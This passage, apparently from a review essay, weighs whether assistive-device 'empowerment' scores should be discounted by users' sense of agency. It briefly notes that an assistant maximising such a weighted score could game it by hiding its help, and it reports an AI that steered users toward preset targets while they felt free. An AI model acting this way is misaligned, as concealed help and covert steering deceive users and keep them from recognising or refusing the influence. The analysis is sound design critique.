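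Discounting control that a person does not feel would also make empowerment depend on their state of mind. Penton, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *The influence of action–outcome contingency on motivation from control*, note that researchers have found an impaired sense of agency in people with schizophrenia. Kaiser, Buciuman and colleagues (2021), in *The Interplay Between Affective Processing and Sense of Agency During Action Regulation*, report a link between depression and strong feelings of lost control. Two people could give the same commands to the same device and get the same results, but the one whose illness impaired their sense of agency would score lower. A treatment that restored that sense would then count as giving them more influence over the cursor.

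Some people may also accept a weaker sense of agency in return for better results. *Optimal Assistance for Object-Rearrangement Tasks in Augmented Reality* (2020) suggests that people who followed computer guidance in a house-cleaning task may have done this. The evidence is tentative, but it fits the dial experiment, in which people chose full help more often than no help. If people make this trade knowingly, penalising it in a score puts the engineer's priorities above theirs.

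### The case for a discount

The best reason to give less weight to control that a person does not feel is that the sense of agency may affect whether people use the control they have. Someone who does not feel in control might stop trying, step in too late or abandon the device. These effects are plausible, but the evidence for them is uneven.

The experiments on motivation mostly vary control itself. Penton and colleagues asked 56 people to press one of four keys on each trial, as randomly as they could. A white dot followed 0, 30, 60 or 90 per cent of presses, depending on the key. In some blocks, dots also appeared independently of the keys. This changed the contingency between pressing and seeing a dot:

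contingency = chance of the outcome after acting − chance of the outcome without acting

Contingency is how much an action changes the chance of an outcome. If someone claps in heavy rain and a raindrop hits them every time, the contingency is zero, because a drop would have hit them anyway. In Penton and colleagues' experiment, contingency affected how fast people pressed keys, and each key's chance of producing a dot affected how often they chose it. The researchers did not ask people to rate their control, and relied on earlier research to connect contingency with the sense of agency. Since contingency is a form of actual control, control may motivate people whether or not they feel it.

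The experiments in Karsh (2026), *How agency shapes behavior and performance*, add to that suspicion. Participants pressed the key that matched an arrow, and some correct presses made the arrow's circle flash white. In two experiments with 24 people each, responses were 6 and 4 milliseconds faster when the key produced an immediate flash than when it produced none or a delayed one. In a third experiment, people came to favour the combinations of colour and key that caused a flash, even if they couldn't say which ones did. These effects are small, and a faster key press is weak evidence that someone would persevere with a difficult robot arm.

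Kaiser and colleagues review evidence closer to everyday life, which links a weak sense of agency to inaction and giving up, and an inflated one to gambling. These links don't show that the sense of agency causes the behaviour, since people who give up may feel less in control as a result. Kaiser and colleagues suggest that a sense of agency makes people more sensitive to rewards and errors, which helps them adjust their behaviour, but they call this model preliminary. The gambling findings also suggest that a stronger sense of agency isn't always better.

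The evidence on readiness to step in is mostly indirect. Three of Tanaka's participants said they lost interest in the task when the fixed stimulation overrode them, and one of them stopped paying attention. But they had lost actual control as well as the feeling of it. Jammes and colleagues (2017) found that drivers took longer to brake in an emergency when they were using cruise control, but a driver who isn't prepared to brake might be slower however much control they felt. A better experiment would change only the sense of agency and then make the machine fail.

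People keep or give up a device for many reasons. *A Review of Sensory Feedback in Upper-Limb Prostheses* links giving up a prosthesis to dissatisfaction with a lack of agency over its movements, but it only suggests that more agency would improve acceptance. *Sensory Feedback in Hand Prostheses* describes people who used a prosthetic hand with a sense of touch in everyday life. Their feeling of agency hardly changed, but the hand felt more like part of them, and they gave this as a reason for wearing it longer than the study required.

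Better technology has not clearly reduced the number of people who stop using a prosthesis. The editorial *Beyond the Device* discusses a survey by Salminger and colleagues in which 44 per cent of users had rejected their prosthesis. Acceptance did not differ significantly between people who lost an arm before 2006 and those who lost one later. The editorial attributes more of the problem to the people who provide care. The review *Upper limb prostheses* lists reliability, comfort, ease of use and intuitive control among users' priorities. The sense of agency may well matter to users, but it is one of several influences on whether they keep using a prosthesis.

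With chatbots, believing that one has control seems to matter more than feeling in control during a task. Beacock and colleagues studied 51 daily users, many of whom kept using chatbots despite serious errors because they felt that AI made them more capable in life. But the study recruited only daily users, so it can't explain why other people give up. The researchers also warn that feeling more capable may not lead to lasting or material gains.

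### Responsibility and meaningful human control

Discounting control that a person does not feel is appealing partly because it seems unfair to hold people responsible for something that never felt like their doing. Pagliari and colleagues describe research in which people had a weaker sense of agency when they obeyed coercive orders than when they chose freely. The people giving the orders also had a weaker sense of agency than when they acted alone. Pagliari and colleagues conclude that a weaker sense of agency inevitably reduces the sense of responsibility.

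Even if giving an order makes people feel less responsible, they are still responsible for what they ordered. Few people would excuse a commander because giving the order didn't feel like acting. The finding is a reason to design the arrangement differently. Didion and colleagues similarly conclude that designers can't rely on an instinctive feeling to make people take responsibility for what a computer does on their instructions.

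Philosophers have tried to define when people control a machine well enough to answer for it, even if they don't direct its every movement. They call this meaningful human control. Tiebosch (2024), in *Empirical Foundations for Meaningful Human Control*, a master's thesis, connects it with the sense of agency. Tiebosch starts from an account by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), which sets two conditions:

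- Tracking: the machine's behaviour responds to the reasons and intentions of the relevant people.
- Tracing: someone can trace the machine's actions back to at least one person who understands both the machine and their own responsibility for it.

In Tiebosch's example, Mark, who has no medical training, tells a diagnostic system to examine a patient. The system does what Mark wants, so it meets the tracking condition. But Mark doesn't understand how it reaches a diagnosis, so he can't fairly take the moral blame for a mistake, and the arrangement fails the tracing condition.

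Neither condition requires Mark to feel in control. The tracing condition requires him to understand what the system does, which depends more on accurate beliefs than on a sense of agency. On this account, a person can be responsible for a correction they didn't feel, provided they knew what the corrector would do.

The tracking condition can even justify ignoring a command. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) distinguish immediate reasons, such as wanting to lock a door, from more distant ones, such as not wanting a burglary. They suggest that a machine should act on an immediate reason only if it doesn't conflict with a more distant one. In Wen's dot task, a wrong key press expresses an immediate intention that conflicts with the goal of reaching the square, so the program may discard the key press.

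Tiebosch argues that research on the sense of agency supports this view of control, because people can feel in control when a machine serves their goals by overriding their commands. The dot task fits this argument better than Collier's robot arm does, since ratings fell as the arm took more control, even though it always served the person's goal. Tiebosch thinks the theory can also explain losses of agency under automation.

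But high agency ratings can't establish that a machine is tracking anyone's reasons. Nakashima and Kumada's participants rated their agency fairly high even when the circle stopped near the goal no matter when they pressed the key. A machine may also be wrong about the person's goal. A player who turns the dot away from the square has usually made a mistake, but may have changed their mind.

### Weighting empowerment by the sense of agency

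An engineer who wanted unfelt control to count for less could multiply the two quantities:

weighted empowerment = empowerment in bits × sense of agency, from 0 to 1

None of the empowerment papers proposes this formula, but it is the simplest way to apply a discount. In the two-target example, the corrector raised the information from aim to outcome to 0.71 bits. Suppose it visibly drags the cursor, so that people's sense of agency is only 0.4. The other figures in the table are also invented.

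| Device | Empowerment (bits) | Sense of agency | Weighted empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrector with a visible drag | 0.71 | 0.4 | 0.28 |
| Weaker device that feels natural | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| The same corrector with the drag hidden | 0.71 | 0.8 | 0.57 |

The formula ranks the weaker device above the corrector with the visible drag. If people want both targets equally often and miss them equally often, the weaker device's 0.40 bits means that they miss about 15 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for the corrector. Someone using the cursor to operate a wheelchair probably wouldn't accept that ranking, though some people might.

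The last row is more worrying because hiding the drag doubles the score without changing how often the person gets the target they want. An assistant trained to maximise the product could therefore raise its score by hiding its help. It could also halve the person's empowerment, to 0.35 bits, and still score higher than with the visible drag if the sense of agency rose to 0.9.

The ranking can also depend on how the engineer turns the same ratings into weights. Suppose people rate the corrector with the visible drag at 3.8 and the weaker device at 6.4, on a scale from 1 to 7. If a rating of 1 counts as zero agency, the weights are 0.47 and 0.90, and the weaker device scores higher, 0.36 to 0.33. If the engineer divides each rating by 7 instead, the weights are 0.54 and 0.91, and the corrector scores higher, 0.39 to 0.37.

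A weight based on ratings also gives little warning when people lose options they aren't using. In Wen's first dot experiment, people with help could no longer steer the dot away once it was roughly on course, yet they rated their control no lower than without help. The loss didn't hinder them because they all wanted to reach the square, but someone who wanted to go elsewhere would have noticed it immediately.

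### Steered choices that feel free

Magicians rely on the fact that people can feel in control when they are not. In a technique called forcing, they lead a spectator to a particular card while the spectator believes the choice was free. *Would you be impressed* gives the example of a magician who asks which colour is "safe", red or black. If the spectator answers red, the magician keeps the red cards because they are safe from being discarded. If the answer is black, the magician discards the black cards because they are safe from being picked. Either way, the red cards remain. People can still believe they chose freely after several repetitions of a trick like this.

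*Forced Yet Free* (Toida, 2026) uses magicians' forcing techniques to separate the sense of having made a decision from the sense of having caused its result. The techniques interfere at different points. In the question about safe cards, the magician decides what the answer means after hearing it. In the Criss-Cross Force, a spectator cuts the deck wherever they like, but the cut doesn't affect which card the magician reveals. Many people still feel they controlled the outcome. In the Position Force, the magician makes one card easier to reach, so people pick it more often, but they could take any card.

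Weighted empowerment handles the first two tricks correctly. The spectator's answer or cut does not affect the result, so the spectator's empowerment over the result is 0 bits, and it remains 0 even when weighted by a strong feeling of freedom.

The score that weights empowerment by how free people feel misses the steering in the Position Force. Suppose there are two cards and 80 per cent of people take the nearer one. Everyone could take either, so their empowerment is 1 bit, and if their feeling of freedom is 0.9, the weighted score is 0.9. That score would be the same if the cards were equally easy to reach. Myers's effective empowerment, which uses the choices people actually make, would fall from 1 bit to 0.72. But it would fall just as far if 80 per cent of people liked that card better.

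Toida also cites an experiment outside magic. Wen, Cao and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that ran the dot task, built forcing techniques into an AI that helped people design a virtual environment. The AI steered the conversation toward a preset target by narrowing the questions and reframing the answers, but people still reported a fairly strong sense of agency.

Toida concludes that "High subjective authorship is not evidence of ethical legitimacy", and that it can be a sign that people have trouble recognising the influence. The paper presents a theory and no new experiment, and Toida accepts that the feeling of having chosen may disappear if the influence is strong or obvious. Toida does not condemn all steering, since one of the cards always has to be nearest. The legitimacy of the influence depends on its purpose, who benefits, whether people can recognise it and whether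 they can refuse or reverse the result, none of which a control rating measures.

### Other ways to take experience into account

**Reporting two results.** The engineer could publish empowerment and the sense of agency side by side. Toida recommends something similar for virtual environments, where researchers would measure how far a design influences a choice separately from whether people feel that the choice was theirs. Kasahara and colleagues show what such a report could look like when a device can trade one quantity for another. They fitted a curve to their data on muscle stimulation:

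sense of agency = 1 / (1 + e^(0.017 × (milliseconds gained − 77.6)))

(Kasahara and colleagues print the exponent with the opposite sign, but in their data agency falls as the gain in speed rises.) The curve gives a sense of agency of 0.79 for no gain in speed, 0.49 for a gain of 80 milliseconds and 0.20 for 160. They chose 80 milliseconds as the point that weights speed and agency equally. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Becoming a Rapid Shooter in a Game Using Embodied Electrical Muscle Stimulation*, studied the same trade-off in a shooting game, with settings tailored to each player.

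Separate results for control and the sense of agency don't determine which device to build, but a designer can weigh them later for a particular use. A goalkeeper might accept a weak sense of agency for an extra 80 milliseconds, which would not help a painter. Training a machine usually requires a single score, and if that score leaves out the sense of agency, training doesn't directly reward the machine for manipulating it.

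The engineer could set a minimum for the sense of agency and maximise empowerment as long as agency stays above it. Collier and colleagues make a similar proposal, to keep agency from falling too far. A minimum limits how much agency a person can lose in exchange for better results. But with a minimum of 0.5, the corrector in the table fails if its drag is visible and passes if it is hidden, so the incentive to conceal help remains.

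An engineer could reduce that incentive by taking ratings only after explaining the help. *FlexGuard* (2025), a paper on wearable devices for strength training, recommends that people know when and why they are getting physical help and be able to stop it immediately. Explaining the help needn't remove the sense of agency, as people in Inoue's version of the dot task still reported more control when they knew about the assistance. A floor could also deny help to the people who need the largest corrections, so those people should be able to waive it.

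Counting only control that people know about would replace the sense of agency with believed control. One version would calculate empowerment twice, from what the device does and from what the person expects it to do, and keep the lower result. The person avoiding the "Send" button would have 0.12 bits until they learned what the corrector does, and 0.71 bits afterwards. A pedestrian who believes that a disconnected crossing button works would have 0 bits, because pressing it has no effect. An assistant could raise this score by explaining what it does, rather than by hiding its involvement, which could raise the weighted score.

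In practice, this need not exclude help that people rely on without noticing, such as power steering, because they only have to predict the result, not how the machine produces it. Misunderstandings are harder to deal with, because someone who has the two targets the wrong way round could still score 0.71 bits. Heitzig and Potham's measure avoids this by counting success and allowing for people's expectations. None of the empowerment papers proposes keeping the lower of two estimates, but theirs comes closest to the idea behind it.

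If people differ in how much they value feeling in control, they could choose how much the machine helps. But adjusting the level of help takes effort, and Collier's participants mostly left the dial where it started. A designer could also steer the choice by making one setting easier to reach.

People may not need to keep making the choice. *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026) compares two ways of getting AI help with a problem. In one, people pressed a button when they wanted help, so they had to keep judging whether they needed it. In the other, a timer started the help according to settings they had chosen. Performance was similar, and people using the timer did not report a loss of agency. A designer could also vary the starting level at random between users to measure how much the default affects their choice.

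Tanaka's second device suggests that engineers can sometimes avoid the trade-off. It applied the current only after detecting electrical activity in the person's own muscle. In a simple reaction task, people were about 23 milliseconds faster than without help. With red and green lights, they were right on 89.2 per cent of trials, which means that at least half a bit of information about the light reached the finger. They rated their control at 5.3 out of 7 on green trials and 6.1 on red ones, compared with 3.5 and 1.5 for the fixed current. However, the device sometimes went off by mistake, and the 12 participants made only simple finger movements.

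Where there is a trade-off, an engineer could explain the correction, calculate empowerment from what people then know they can do, report control ratings separately and let each person set a limit on the help. No published work on empowerment proposes this combination, and nobody has tested it. It would at least treat unnoticed help and unwanted help differently. If people understand a correction and want to keep it, a low control rating may be a reason to improve how the correction feels, but not to remove it.
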